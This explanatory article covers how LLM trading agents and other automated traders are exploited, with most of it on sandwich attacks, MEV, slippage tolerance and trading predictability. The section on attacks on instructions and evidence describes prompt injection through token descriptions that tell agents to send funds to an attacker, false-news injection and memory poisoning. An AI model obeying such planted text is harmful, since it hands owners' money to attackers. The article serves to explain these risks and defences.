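# How LLM trading agents are exploited by other automated traders

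## Automated markets and the agents that trade in them

An LLM trading agent uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to read market data and text and decide on trades or transfers, which other software executes. These agents became retail products during 2026. They trade from brokerage accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and a growing number of setups execute orders without a person approving each one. Older kinds of automated traders were already common in these markets, and some profit directly from other traders' habits and mistakes.

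The clearest record of programs taking money from other programs comes from public blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly and extend in batches called blocks. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, the ledger also holds smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move assets by fixed rules. Exchanges and lenders that run as smart contracts are collectively called decentralised finance, or DeFi. Anyone can read every completed transaction on these blockchains and many pending ones.

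### One swap, from wallet to block

Suppose a trader holds 10,000 USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar, and wants ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency. The trader's wallet contains a private key rather than coins. The key is a secret number that produces digital signatures, and the ledger records which balances it controls. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works on connecting AI agents to blockchains, describes signing power as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever has the key has the money. If a thief copies the key, nobody can cancel it, whereas a web service can narrow or cancel a customer's access.

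The counterparty in this swap is a smart contract, which cannot take the trader's USDC until the trader grants it a token approval. An approval lets one contract move up to a stated amount of one token out of the wallet. Many trading sites ask for an unlimited amount so that the user doesn't have to approve again and pay another fee next time. The approval lasts until the owner changes it, and the contract needs no further signature to use it. If a trader approves the wrong contract, that contract can therefore empty the wallet of that token weeks after the trade.

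With the approval in place, the wallet software writes the swap transaction, which specifies the contract to call, the amount of USDC to spend, the smallest amount of ETH the trader will accept, a deadline, and a fee, called gas, for the network's computing work. The wallet signs the transaction and sends it to a computer on the network, which passes it on to others. The transaction then waits in the mempool, where anyone can see it before it executes. Ethereum adds a block about every twelve seconds. When a block includes the swap, every computer in the network runs the contract's code on the same inputs and gets the same result: the USDC leaves the wallet and the ETH arrives. If a condition fails, such as when the pool would now pay out too little ETH, the contract cancels the whole swap, and the trader keeps the USDC but loses the fee.

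As Algithami puts it, "There is no undo button for blockchain transactions." A card company can return a disputed payment, and a stock exchange can cancel trades made at clearly wrong prices, but a blockchain has no authority that can do either. Any checks an owner wants on an agent therefore have to happen before the transaction is signed.

### How a pool sets its price

The contract in this example is an automated market maker, which trades from a pool of two tokens at a price that a formula sets. In the most common design the product of the two reserves must stay the same through every trade, once the pool has set its fee aside. Write x for the pool's USDC, y for its ETH, f for the fee and q for the USDC that the trader pays in. The ETH paid out, Δy, has to satisfy

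(x + (1 − f)q)(y − Δy) = xy

which rearranges to the form that Wen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *EVAGE*, give for a constant-product pool:

Δy = y(1 − f)q / (x + (1 − f)q)

Suppose the pool holds 1,000,000 USDC and 500 ETH, which makes the price 2,000 USDC per ETH, and charges a 0.3% fee. At that price 10,000 USDC would buy 5 ETH, but under the formula the trader receives about 4.936. The fee accounts for a small part of the shortfall. The rest is price impact, because the trade itself makes ETH scarcer in the pool and raises the price to about 2,040 USDC for the next buyer. In a pool a hundredth as large, with 10,000 USDC and 5 ETH, the same order would buy only about 2.5 ETH, half of what the displayed price suggests. New and obscure tokens usually trade in small pools.

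Newer exchanges such as Uniswap V3 let the people who fund a pool limit their money to price bands they choose. The arithmetic differs, but a large order still moves the price against the trader, and the price moves abruptly when the order reaches a band with little money in it.

Other trades can change the pool's price between the time a trader sees a quote and the time the swap executes. Traders therefore set a slippage tolerance, which is how much worse than the quoted price they will accept before the contract cancels the trade. With a quote of 4.936 ETH and a tolerance of 1%, the signed message specifies a minimum of about 4.886 ETH. If the tolerance is very tight, the trade often fails, and the trader pays a fee each time. A loose tolerance makes the trade more likely to execute, but anyone reading the mempool can see how bad a price the trader will accept.

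### Searchers and block builders

Searchers run bots that scan the mempool for maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. They usually rely on block builders, specialised firms and programs that fill a block with transactions and hand it to the validator whose turn it is to publish.

Wen and colleagues describe a typical sandwich attack, which begins when a bot notices a large pending purchase of ETH. The bot calculates how much the purchase will raise the price, then prepares its own purchase to go immediately before it and a sale to go immediately after. It bundles these with the victim's transaction in a fixed order and sends the bundle to a builder, offering part of the profit as a fee. The victim's trade still goes through, but at or near the worst price that the slippage tolerance allows. The attacker also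 takes some risk, since the victim's transaction may fail or a rival bot may win the same opportunity.

A lot of MEV has no such victim. For example, when a token is cheaper in one pool than in another, an arbitrage bot buys it in the first and sells it in the second, which brings the two prices back together.

Traders can keep a transaction out of the public mempool by sending it directly to block builders, which is called private routing. Some chains have no public mempool. On Base, a network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum, a single central operator orders transactions, and Wen and colleagues note that the queue is private. In both cases, the trader relies on whoever orders the transactions not to misuse what they can see.

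When an agent trades stocks through a brokerage account, the broker holds the assets, checks each order and passes it to an exchange or a trading firm. Strangers can't inspect the order in a public queue before it executes, so the agent is far less open to attacks on transaction ordering than one with an Ethereum wallet, though both trade on information they read.

### One decision of an LLM trading agent

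Most published designs share one skeleton. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write it as a function:

π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price)

Here m is a snapshot of the market, with opening, high, low and closing prices, trading volume and some technical indicators. All the text goes into x, including news, social media posts, company fundamentals and analysts' comments. The action is buy, sell or hold, and the last two numbers are prices at which the position should close automatically, to take a profit or limit a loss. Wang and Saxena's own test agent is 130 lines of Python around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. They chose this simple design because more elaborate ones call a model many times and take minutes to decide, by which time the news has lost its trading value.

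A timer or a price alert starts the program. It fetches prices from a data service and headlines from a feed. If it trades on a blockchain, it may also fetch a token's metadata, which consists of the token's name, symbol, description and links. The token's creator can write anything in these fields, so anyone willing to pay the small cost of issuing a token can get text to every agent that looks it up. The program then retrieves stored memory, such as notes on earlier trades or on the owner's preferences. It joins all of this into one long text, under standing instructions from whoever set the agent up, and sends the text to the model. The model replies in a fixed format with an action and an amount. Ordinary code reads the reply, checks it against any limits the owner has set, and either sends an order to the broker or has the wallet sign a transaction.

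The private key is commonly kept out of the model's reach. In the agent wallets that Coinbase launched in February 2026, secure hardware holds the keys apart from the model's prompts, according to The Paypers' *Coinbase launches agentic wallets for autonomous AI agents*. Circle, a payments company, has a similar product that splits the key into two shares, and its *Agent Wallets* states that the agent never sees either. Such designs make it much harder to trick the agent into revealing the key through malicious text. They don't prevent bad trades, because the signing software signs any trade the model requests if the amount is within the limits.

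### Attacks on instructions and attacks on evidence

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and computes what is likely to come next. The owner's orders, a headline and a stranger's description of a crypto token all enter through that sequence. Developers label the parts by origin and train models to give the operator's words more weight than fetched material. But the labels are themselves tokens, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that holds most of the time. A conventional database can accept a customer's name through a channel that it never treats as a command, whatever the name contains, whereas a language model has no such channel. A designer can keep untrusted text away from the model that picks the trades, but then the model cannot trade on the news.

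Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The attacker places text in something the model will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a token description might include an instruction for any agent reading it to send funds to a certain address. Wang and Saxena call this an attack on the control plane, the part of the input that defines the agent's task.

Information injection, the study's main subject, targets the data plane, meaning the facts the agent uses to do its job. The attacker publishes false news or data but gives the agent no orders. For example, if the attacker fabricates a report that a chief executive has been arrested, the agent sells because its unaltered instructions tell it to act on such news. The attacker in the study needs only a public account to post from.

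The method is older than language models. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost an estimated $136 billion in value. Wang and Saxena observe that people on a trading desk had those minutes to doubt the message, while an unsupervised agent can trade on it immediately. They add that many agents read the same feeds under nearly identical instructions, so one false post could move many portfolios the same way.

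The two attacks call for different defences. A developer can train the model to ignore injected commands from unauthorised sources, and a trading agent with a firm goal already has some resistance to them. False evidence contains no illegitimate order to detect. Wang and Saxena argue that no filter looking only at the content can tell a report of an invented arrest from breaking news of a real one, because the two read alike. The filter would need information about where the report came from, or something outside the text to compare it with.

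In a memory injection attack, an attacker plants false records in an agent's stored history. A record may be a fake order from the owner or a false claim about the market. In both cases the attack persists because the agent keeps retrieving the record for later decisions.

### Bots, assistants and LLM traders

The term "AI agent" covers programs with quite different weaknesses. A rule-based bot follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance, such as trading when the price gap between two pools exceeds the fees. Most searchers' bots are of this type because they need to be fast. Wen and colleagues use language models to write such bots but not to trade live, because a model takes too long to respond. Rule-based bots don't take headlines as input, so false ones can't mislead them, and they fail only in situations that their rules handle badly.

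An LLM trader gets a goal and some limits, then picks its own trades. With a chat assistant connected to a wallet or brokerage account, the user chooses the trade, for example by typing a request to buy $200 of Ford stock, and the assistant places the order. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of autonomous financial agents, sets four conditions for such an agent: it keeps assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions independently, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges and other agents. The survey excludes fixed-rule bots, chatbots that only advise, and "co-pilot" tools whose user confirms every trade.

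The boundary can also fall within a single product. Mao and colleagues grade autonomy from level 0, where the program only recommends trades, to level 3, where people set only goals and constraints. At level 1 the program executes pre-approved kinds of transaction and people handle the exceptions, and at level 2 it trades broadly within a policy that people review from time to time. A customer can often move the same product up this scale by changing a setting or rewording a request. For example, the model has little to decide when told to "buy $200 of Ford" but makes nearly every decision when told to "watch the market overnight and act on what you find."

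### Deployment in 2026

Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, released its Agentic Wallets in February. The company complained that existing agents were "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point," according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. In June it released Coinbase for Agents, which connects ChatGPT, Claude or another assistant to a customer's ordinary exchange account.

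The stockbroker Robinhood opened a test version of agentic trading in May. Customers with some technical skill could connect their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets models call outside tools. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported the second figure as transactions, but Robinhood's wording is broader, and a tool use may be only a price check. The average is about 200 uses per account per day, which looks more like programs polling for data than like orders.

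The same announcement introduced Robinhood Agents, an in-app version for people with no technical knowledge, which runs on models from OpenAI and other laboratories. Roberts wrote that all of the firm's roughly 29 million customers would have access starting that week, but Robinhood described the product as "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers," so the 29 million figure measures potential reach. Each agent can use only the money in a dedicated account. By default, the customer must approve every trade, but they can turn this requirement off. A planned feature, Loops, will let an agent run a strategy repeatedly, including overnight. Roberts also names eToro and Public among the firms that let customers connect their own agents.

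In June, Interactive Brokers added ChatGPT and Grok to its existing connection with Claude and extended the connection from shares and funds to options and futures. Customers still had to review and confirm every order before it reached the market, according to the company statement in yam News' *Interactive Brokers擴大人工智慧整合能力，將ChatGPT和Grok新增至其不斷擴充的代理交易工具組中* (2026). By 22 October, connected models could monitor the market and submit orders without approval for each trade, according to Bulusu's *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* (2026). Charles Schwab has been more cautious. On 15 October it described a limited pilot that lets traders connect one model and bars that model from moving client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

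An attacker's potential gain depends heavily on the type of account. Coinbase's documentation, as of 1 December, lists controls for exchange accounts that Coinbase enforces on its own servers, where neither the agent nor any text it reads can change them. Customers can cap the value of a single order and of all orders over 24 hours, but there is no cap by default. No tool can withdraw funds, except for payments of up to 5 USDC to approved data providers. An agent under these controls can still make very bad trades among the roughly 900 crypto trading pairs Coinbase has listed, but it cannot send the account's balance to an attacker.

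An agent with a blockchain wallet has many more options. It can typically trade tokens that anyone has created and grant approvals to contracts that anyone has written. It may also be able to pay anyone. EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Wallet MCP for AI-Agent Blockchain Transactions* (2026) reported on 4 December that Coinbase's Wallet MCP, a separate tool, lets agents start blockchain transactions and send funds. Wallets can also have spending limits, but these cap a loss without making it recoverable.

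Liability for an agent's losses is unsettled. Coinbase tells customers that they alone are responsible for reviewing and authorising what an agent does. Robinhood does not consider hosting an agent to be financial advice. Roberts says the legal position is unclear.

### What counts as predation

Predation here means that one automated actor profits at another's expense by exploiting its predictable or manipulable behaviour. The sandwich attack exploits predictability, because the attacker knows that the victim's program will complete its purchase at any price within its tolerance. Attackers who inject instructions or spread false news exploit manipulability by changing what the agent does and then profiting from the change. Ordinary arbitrage between two pools is not predation, because the bot profits from a price gap without making anyone's trade worse.

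Losses from an agent's own mistakes don't count as exploitation either. Coinbase found in its tests that weaker models sometimes order the wrong product, such as ether priced in dollars when the user wanted ether priced in USDC. A loss from such an error counts only if another program provokes the error or waits to take advantage of it. Theft by stolen password or key doesn't count, because the thief would succeed even if the agent were switched off. An injected instruction that leads the agent to send the money itself does count, because the attack works through the agent's behaviour.

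Sometimes a person deceives the trading agent manually. Such cases are good evidence of what can deceive an agent, but weaker evidence that other programs are already doing it without human help.

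## Why predictable traders lose money in theory

The pool's pricing formula and the victim's slippage tolerance together determine how much a sandwich attack can take. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC and charges no fee, and an agent spends 20,000 USDC on ETH. If nobody interferes, the agent receives

1,000 × 20,000 / (2,000,000 + 20,000) ≈ 9.90 ETH

With a tolerance of 1%, the signed transaction accepts any amount down to 99% of the expected amount, or about 9.80 ETH. The more ETH a bot buys ahead of the agent, the less the agent gets. If the payout would fall below 9.80 ETH, the contract cancels the agent's swap and the attack fails. *The Walls Have Ears* (2025), a study of sandwich attacks across blockchains, includes this rule in its model. The agent can therefore lose at most about 0.1 ETH, or roughly $200. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the limit is about $20.

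The victim's largest possible loss is roughly the value of the trade multiplied by the tolerance. *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2022) proves that the bot's profit cannot exceed the victim's loss, so the tolerance limits both. The bot also pays network fees on two transactions, so the attack cannot be profitable if those fees exceed the victim's largest possible loss. At the fee of $4 per swap that the paper assumes, a $20,000 trade is safe from a profit-seeking bot at any tolerance below 0.04%, and a $1,000 trade is safe at any tolerance below 0.8%.

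### What a tight tolerance costs

Prices also move when no one is attacking, and a tight tolerance can cancel trades then as well. Heimbach and Wattenhofer measured these movements over 120,000 blocks in January 2021 on Uniswap V2, then the busiest version of that exchange. In its pool of USDC and ether, the price moved against a buyer by more than about 0.1% from one block to the next in roughly 5% of blocks, and by more than about 0.3% in 1% of them. For an agent with a 0.1% tolerance, about one trade in twenty would have failed without any attack. A failed swap costs about a quarter of the usual fee, and the agent then has to try again at a price that has already moved against it.

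Heimbach and Wattenhofer then simulated a $10,000 trade in every block. At the 0.5% tolerance that Uniswap suggested to all its users, 253 of the 120,000 trades failed, but bots could have profitably attacked nearly all the rest, because each trade put $50 at risk and an attacker would have paid $8 in fees. An algorithm that set the tolerance from the trade's size, the current fee and the pool's recent movements left no trade worth attacking, though 6,814 failed. If bots had attacked every trade worth attacking, the algorithm would have cut the average cost per trade from about $51 to about $1.40.

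The method worked less well for large trades. At $100,000 per trade in the same pool, 14,697 trades failed and 101,371 remained attackable. The method also depends on high fees. On a network where a swap costs four cents, a $10,000 trade would need a tolerance of 0.0008% to make an attack unprofitable, and ordinary price movements would constantly cancel such trades.

### An agent as hunter and target

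Ye, Xu and Wu (2026), in *When AI Agents Meet MEV*, modelled an agent that looks for MEV and can lose money to other searchers at the same time. The agent watches the price of one pair of tokens on several blockchains. It buys where the price is low, sends the tokens over a bridge, which is a service that moves tokens between blockchains, and sells where the price is high. It chooses how much to spend by the formula

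x\* = p(μ − p) / (λσ²)

Here p is the price on the first blockchain, μ is the price the agent expects on the second when the tokens arrive, σ² is the variance of that later price, and λ is the agent's aversion to risk. The agent trades more when the expected price gap is wide and less when the later price is uncertain. The developer sets λ as a fixed number, and anyone can estimate the other terms from public prices, so outsiders can use the formula to predict fairly well what the agent will do.

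If an attacker buys first and raises the price from p₀ by Δp, the agent's loss in the model is

L = x · Δp / p₀

For a 20,000 USDC trade and a 1% rise in price, the formula gives $200, the same as the worked example. It leaves out the agent's own effect on the price. It also leaves out slippage tolerance, which in practice limits Δp.

Even small losses matter because profits are thin. Ye and colleagues found that ether's price on Ethereum differed by an average of 0.044% from its price on Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. On a $50,000 trade, that gap is worth $22, or about $17 after costs. If the agent accepts a price up to 0.1% worse than quoted, an attacker could take up to $50, about three times the expected profit.

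Human traders vary their timing and trade sizes with mood and attention, but an agent that checks prices at fixed intervals, trades whenever the price gap passes a threshold and computes its size by formula leaves a regular public record of times, amounts and routes. Ye and colleagues define an observer's accuracy as the chance of correctly predicting both the approximate time and the starting blockchain of the next trade. They state that for a fully deterministic agent this accuracy approaches 100% as the record grows, because the observer can learn the agent's policy exactly.

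They don't prove this, and it is not true of every deterministic program. For example, a program can time its trades with a pseudorandom number generator, which produces a deterministic sequence that outsiders can't predict without knowing its secret starting value. The argument holds only if the policy is simple enough to infer from past trades and the observer can see most of the data it uses.

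Predicting a trade is valuable to an attacker when private routing hides the transaction, or when the attacker can profit by acting before the transaction exists. An ordinary sandwich attack requires no prediction, because the pending trade's size and minimum payout are visible in the mempool. Randomizing the trade beforehand doesn't protect the trader once the signed transaction is public.

The second situation arises when the agent sends tokens over a bridge from one blockchain to another. The transfer appears on the first blockchain before the tokens arrive on the second, so an observer can infer that a sale is coming and trade ahead of it. Ye and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which arbitrage over a bridge took 242 seconds on average, against 9 seconds for traders who already held tokens on both blockchains. Holding tokens on both gives observers far less time to react, but it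 means keeping money idle on several blockchains.

A slippage tolerance gives weaker protection against this kind of attack because it only limits how far the price can move between the quote and the trade. If the agent requests its quote after the attacker has moved the price, the bad price becomes the baseline. But the attacker takes more risk than in a sandwich attack, because other arbitrage bots may push the price back before the agent trades.

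### The simulated observer

Ye and colleagues tested predictability with a simulated agent that traded about once every ten periods, spent about 10,000 each time and preferred certain routes. An observer used the agent's last 20 trades to predict the next one, taking the median gap between trades as its timing and the most common route as its route. They then added increasing noise to the agent's timing, trade size and route, on a "protection level" scale from 0 to 1, and ran 30 trials at each level.

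| Protection level | Route right | Time right | Time and route both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 96.1% | 88.0% |
| 0.4 | 83.5% | 64.0% | 54.2% |
| 0.6 | 68.3% | 42.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.8 | 52.5% | 31.6% | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 31.4% | 25.6% | 7.6% |

The agent's route stayed predictable for longer than its timing. At level 0.4, the observer still predicted the route correctly five times out of six, and so could usually tell which pool to watch.

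The perfect score at level 0 is almost guaranteed because the median of a fixed interval is that interval. The simulated agent trades on a timer and contains no language model, so the result shows how quickly a simple observer fails as noise increases, not how regularly a real LLM agent trades. A better observer might cope with more noise, but a real agent that responds to prices and news would rarely trade on such an even schedule.

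The simulation also doesn't measure financial losses. An observer who predicts half of the trades doesn't necessarily take half as much money as one who predicts them all, because trades differ in value, wrong guesses cost the attacker money, and the agent's slippage tolerance may already limit the loss. The accuracy score doesn't include trade size, which largely determines the loss.

### What randomness costs the agent

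Random timing makes the agent late for some opportunities, and price gaps between blockchains close quickly. The cost of random trade sizes is easier to work out. If the agent adds noise with variance s² to its best trade size, Ye and colleagues' formula for the expected loss of utility, meaning profit after a deduction for risk, is

λσ²s² / (2p²)

The loss grows with the square of the noise. Given the formula for the best size, this means that noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the usual trade size reduces the trade's expected benefit before fees by only 1%, while noise of 50% reduces it by 25%.

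Small amounts of noise therefore cost the agent little, but they may also give little protection. *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?* (Lin, Li and Lai, 2026) analyses sandwich attacks on trades whose exact size is secret, and finds that the attacker's guaranteed profit depends only on the smallest size consistent with what has leaked. An agent whose purchases always fall between 18,000 and 22,000 USDC is therefore about as exposed as one known to spend 18,000. At a 1% slippage tolerance, the attacker's guaranteed profit is about $180, compared with $200 for a known purchase of 20,000 USDC. Hiding whether the agent is buying or selling helps much more, because no single opening trade can get ahead of both a purchase and a sale.

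Ye and colleagues conclude that moderate randomization, at a protection level of about 0.4 to 0.6, cuts exposure to MEV by more than half for a modest loss of profit. The evidence is weak, because they predicted the savings from a formula and did not measure avoided losses. They chose the range because the curves for profit and protection cross there, but the curves have different scales, so rescaling an axis would move the crossing. The best level is where a little more randomization would cost as much as it saves, and finding it requires an estimate of how much attackers actually take.

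### Whether language models make agents harder to predict

The randomness in a language model's output does not necessarily make its trades unpredictable. The software usually picks each next token by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how often the draw lands on less likely tokens. Algithami notes that a model's output therefore varies between runs on identical inputs. But only the order matters to an attacker, and two differently worded analyses can end in the same order to buy.

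Experiments suggest that LLMs' final choices vary very little. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a probability of 49% and "0" otherwise. The models answered "0" almost every time. Raising the temperature of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum had essentially no effect, and seven other models behaved the same way.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) found the same tendency in six newer models and tested whether an opponent could profit from it. In Foster's game, one player wins more by matching the opponent's choice and the other by avoiding a match. Raising the first player's prize for one option makes that option tempting, but the player should still choose it only half the time, because the opponent can exploit any lean towards it. When the prize was largest, all six models chose the tempting option at least 95% of the time if they reasoned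 before answering. In an earlier experiment, 96% of people chose it too. In many replies, the models worked out the correct odds and then picked one option anyway.

More reasoning made the choices more regular. When Foster prescribed unequal odds, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning picked the less likely option in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers, but in only 46 of 3,840 after reasoning. When the models could see their earlier choices and had to split them evenly, five of the six switched options in 80–99% of consecutive decisions, compared with about 50% for a fair coin. A trading agent that rereads notes on its past trades could develop similar habits, though these experiments did not involve trading.

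Foster also gave the models a random number tool, and all six then followed prescribed odds closely. In the game, however, they could choose whether to use it, and Google's Gemma 4 did so in only 7% of decisions when the tempting prize was large. Against four of the six, an opponent who had studied a sample of the model's choices could still earn about 4–14% more than fair play would allow. The gains against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. The lesson for developers is to put the random draw in the ordinary code around the model, with odds fixed in advance.

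An LLM trading agent may be harder for outsiders to predict than the models were for Foster's opponent. The models saw the same few prompts repeatedly, and even the order of the options changed some of their answers. A trading agent's prompt changes with every price and headline, and includes private instructions and memory. An observer who knows that the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt may still not know what the prompt is.

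An opponent could partly make up for that ignorance when many agents share a model. Foster points out that experience against one agent could help it against others that use the same model in a similar setup. If so, a popular model is worth studying even when each of its users trades small amounts.

Different models may also behave alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining parts were still correlated across models, more strongly for more capable pairs. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging the responses of any number of such models would still leave about half of a single model's unexplained variation. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per scenario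 before comparing models, so their result concerns shared tendencies and is little evidence of how predictable any one trade is.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar finding from a prediction market, in which ten AI forecasters carried about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. However, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which such agents followed the crowd less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. None of the studies it reviews measured herding among agents in live markets. Later experiments directly test a separate matter, traders' similar reactions to a single headline.

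### Traders known to be forced to sell

Economists had studied losses from predictable trading long before automated agents. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models a market of large traders, such as hedge funds, in which one has to sell because its lenders demand cash or its own rules require it. The others know this, so they sell at the same time, drive the price down further, and then buy back at the lower price.

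In one numerical example, two traders each hold eight shares of an asset priced at 116, and every share sold lowers the price by 1. If the distressed trader could sell all eight in secret, the price would fall to 108 and the sale would raise 896. But the other trader sells eight shares at the same time, so the price falls to 100 and the distressed trader receives only 864. The price recovers to 110 as the other trader buys, but by then the distressed trader has no shares left to sell.

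A trader that is forced to sell is much easier to exploit than an agent with regular habits, because it cannot wait. An LLM trading agent comes closest to that position when it sets a stop-loss price on a holding, since a fall to that price triggers a sale even if the model would now choose to hold. Brunnermeier and Pedersen list stop-loss orders among the rules that can expose a trader, and they attribute part of the 1987 stock market crash to traders who sold ahead of funds with known selling rules. They advise keeping such rules confidential and flexible.

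A predator can also cause the forced sale by pushing the price down until the victim has to sell, and that sale may push other traders past their own limits. The danger is greater when many agents follow similar rules. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models wealth-management agents built on a few shared language models. In the paper's model, making the agents' automatic rules less alike reduced synchronized selling, but spreading clients across different language-model providers did not.

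But being predictable does not always cost a trader money. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, predation is profitable when the market is thin and the distressed trader's holding is large compared with what other traders can afford to buy. When the others have plenty of money to spend, they compete for the shares and start buying at once, so the seller can get a better price by announcing the sale in advance. An agent selling a few hundred dollars of a heavily traded stock therefore faces little risk from this kind of attack, but one that has to sell an obscure token that trades in a small pool may have no other buyers.

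Competition among predators also affects the two kinds of attack differently. Brunnermeier and Pedersen found that predation is most severe when there are few predators. When there are more, each tries to buy back before the others, so the price falls less. In Lin and colleagues' model of sandwich attacks, equally capable bots bid for the right to trade immediately before and after the victim. Their entire expected profit goes to whoever sells that right, and the victim pays the same bad price however many bots take part.

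## What blockchain records show about sandwich attacks

Public blockchains keep every completed trade in order, so researchers can look for sandwich attacks after the fact. They have measured miner extractable value (MEV) since *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019), which introduced the term and documented bots competing for profitable positions in Ethereum's blocks. *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (Qin, Zhou and Gervais, 2021) counted 94,956 sandwich attacks on Ethereum in April 2021 alone, and later studies still adapt its detection rules.

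### How researchers detect a sandwich

A detection program scans the trades in one pool for a sequence in which one trader buys a token, another trader buys the same token, and the first then sells about as much as it bought. The record doesn't show intent, and innocent trades can form the same sequence. A market maker that buys and sells all day in a busy pool will sometimes buy just before a stranger's purchase and sell just after it.

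It is also hard to tell who made each trade. The address that calls a pool often belongs to a router, a shared contract that passes on trades for many unrelated users, so a program that identifies traders by this address alone can count two users as one attacker. It can also count one attacker as two users when the attacker buys from one account and sells from another.

Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, show that a simple search can produce many false matches. In trades from January to September 2025 on five second-layer networks (cheaper blockchains built on top of Ethereum), they found about 54,500 sandwich-shaped sequences, nearly all of them on Base. A real attacker sells what it bought and scales its purchase to the victim's trade. Depending on the network, only 5–25% of the sequences ended with a sale within 10% of the size of the first purchase,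 and the size of that purchase bore little relation to the size of the supposed victim's trade. After fees, the median sequence lost money on every network. They conclude that about 95% of the sequences fail basic economic checks.

The researchers attribute the scarcity of real attacks to private queues. On these networks, a bot can't pay a block builder to place its trades directly around the victim's. In their model, the trades land in the right order in the same block only 5–20% of the time, so an attack is profitable only if the victim trades at least $1,500–3,000. On four of the five networks, the median trade in the victim's position was smaller than that.

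*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) allows up to five blocks between the purchase and the sale on most blockchains, whereas Gogol and colleagues looked only within single blocks. It also filters more strictly, keeping only bots that behave like habitual attackers. A bot must have at least 100 sandwiches, at least 60% of them profitable, and these must account for at least a quarter of its trades.

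The researchers applied these rules to records from six blockchains for July 2023 to June 2026. They counted only attacks on protected trades, meaning trades sent by a private route or under an ordering rule intended to prevent front-running.

| Blockchain | Attacks | Bots | Bots' profit before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28,042,725 | 8,631 | $383.4 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $901,069 |
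| Ethereum | 30,607 | 7 | $622,358 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $3,031 |
| Arbitrum | 0 | 0 | – |
| Monad | 0 | 0 | – |

The Ethereum count barely changes with the cut-off for a bot's share of sandwich trades, but the Solana count changes a lot. Raising the cut-off from 25% to 60% would reduce the Solana total to 15.6 million attacks, and lowering it to 10% would increase the total to 34.9 million.

### Private routing on Ethereum

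Most Ethereum traders now avoid the public mempool. Heimbach and colleagues found that the share of swaps visible there before execution fell from 60% in mid-2023 to under 20% in mid-2026. Over those three years, 195 bots made about 1.79 million sandwich attacks on public trades, compared with 30,607 on private ones.

Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, studied November and December 2024 in more detail. They started from the labels of ZeroMEV, a service that classifies transactions, and counted an attack only if one address traded both before and after somebody else in the same block. They treated a victim's trade as private if an archive of the public mempool had no record of it. They found 117,581 attacks on public trades and 2,932 on private ones. Victims of the private attacks lost $409,237 in total, with a median loss of $26.85. One bot made about 65% of these attacks,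 and the block explorer Etherscan associates its address with the name jaredfromsubway.eth.

Their transaction counts also suggest that about one in 30 public swaps fell victim to a confirmed attack, compared with about one in 2,800 private swaps. Private routing probably explains only part of this very wide gap, because many private swaps come from professional bots that are hard to sandwich. Many victims seem to have decided that private routing is safer. Within 60 days of a first public sandwich, 37% of them began using it, and the share was 54% among those attacked seven times.

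Mancino and Rezzoli's method counts a public trade as private when the mempool archive misses it, which makes their estimate of private attacks too high, though they describe their estimates as lower bounds. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer private attacks in the same period and attribute part of the difference to outages in the archive. The dollar values are also doubtful. The largest profit that Mancino and Rezzoli list is $37,965, nearly 14 times the largest loss, although a bot can't earn more from a sandwich than its victims lose. That figure, which makes up 13% of all the profit they report, may include the bot's other trades or a pricing error.

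### How private trades leak

The seven Ethereum bots that Heimbach and colleagues identified probably belong to one operator. Their code is similar, one account had funded or deployed all of them, and the first six ran in succession, each replacing the previous one within a week. They made $254,566 after fees, or about $8 per attack. Their purchases typically landed 58 transactions ahead of the victim's, whereas a bot attacking a public trade usually places its purchase right before that trade. The operator seems to have known which trades were coming but not exactly where in the block they would land.

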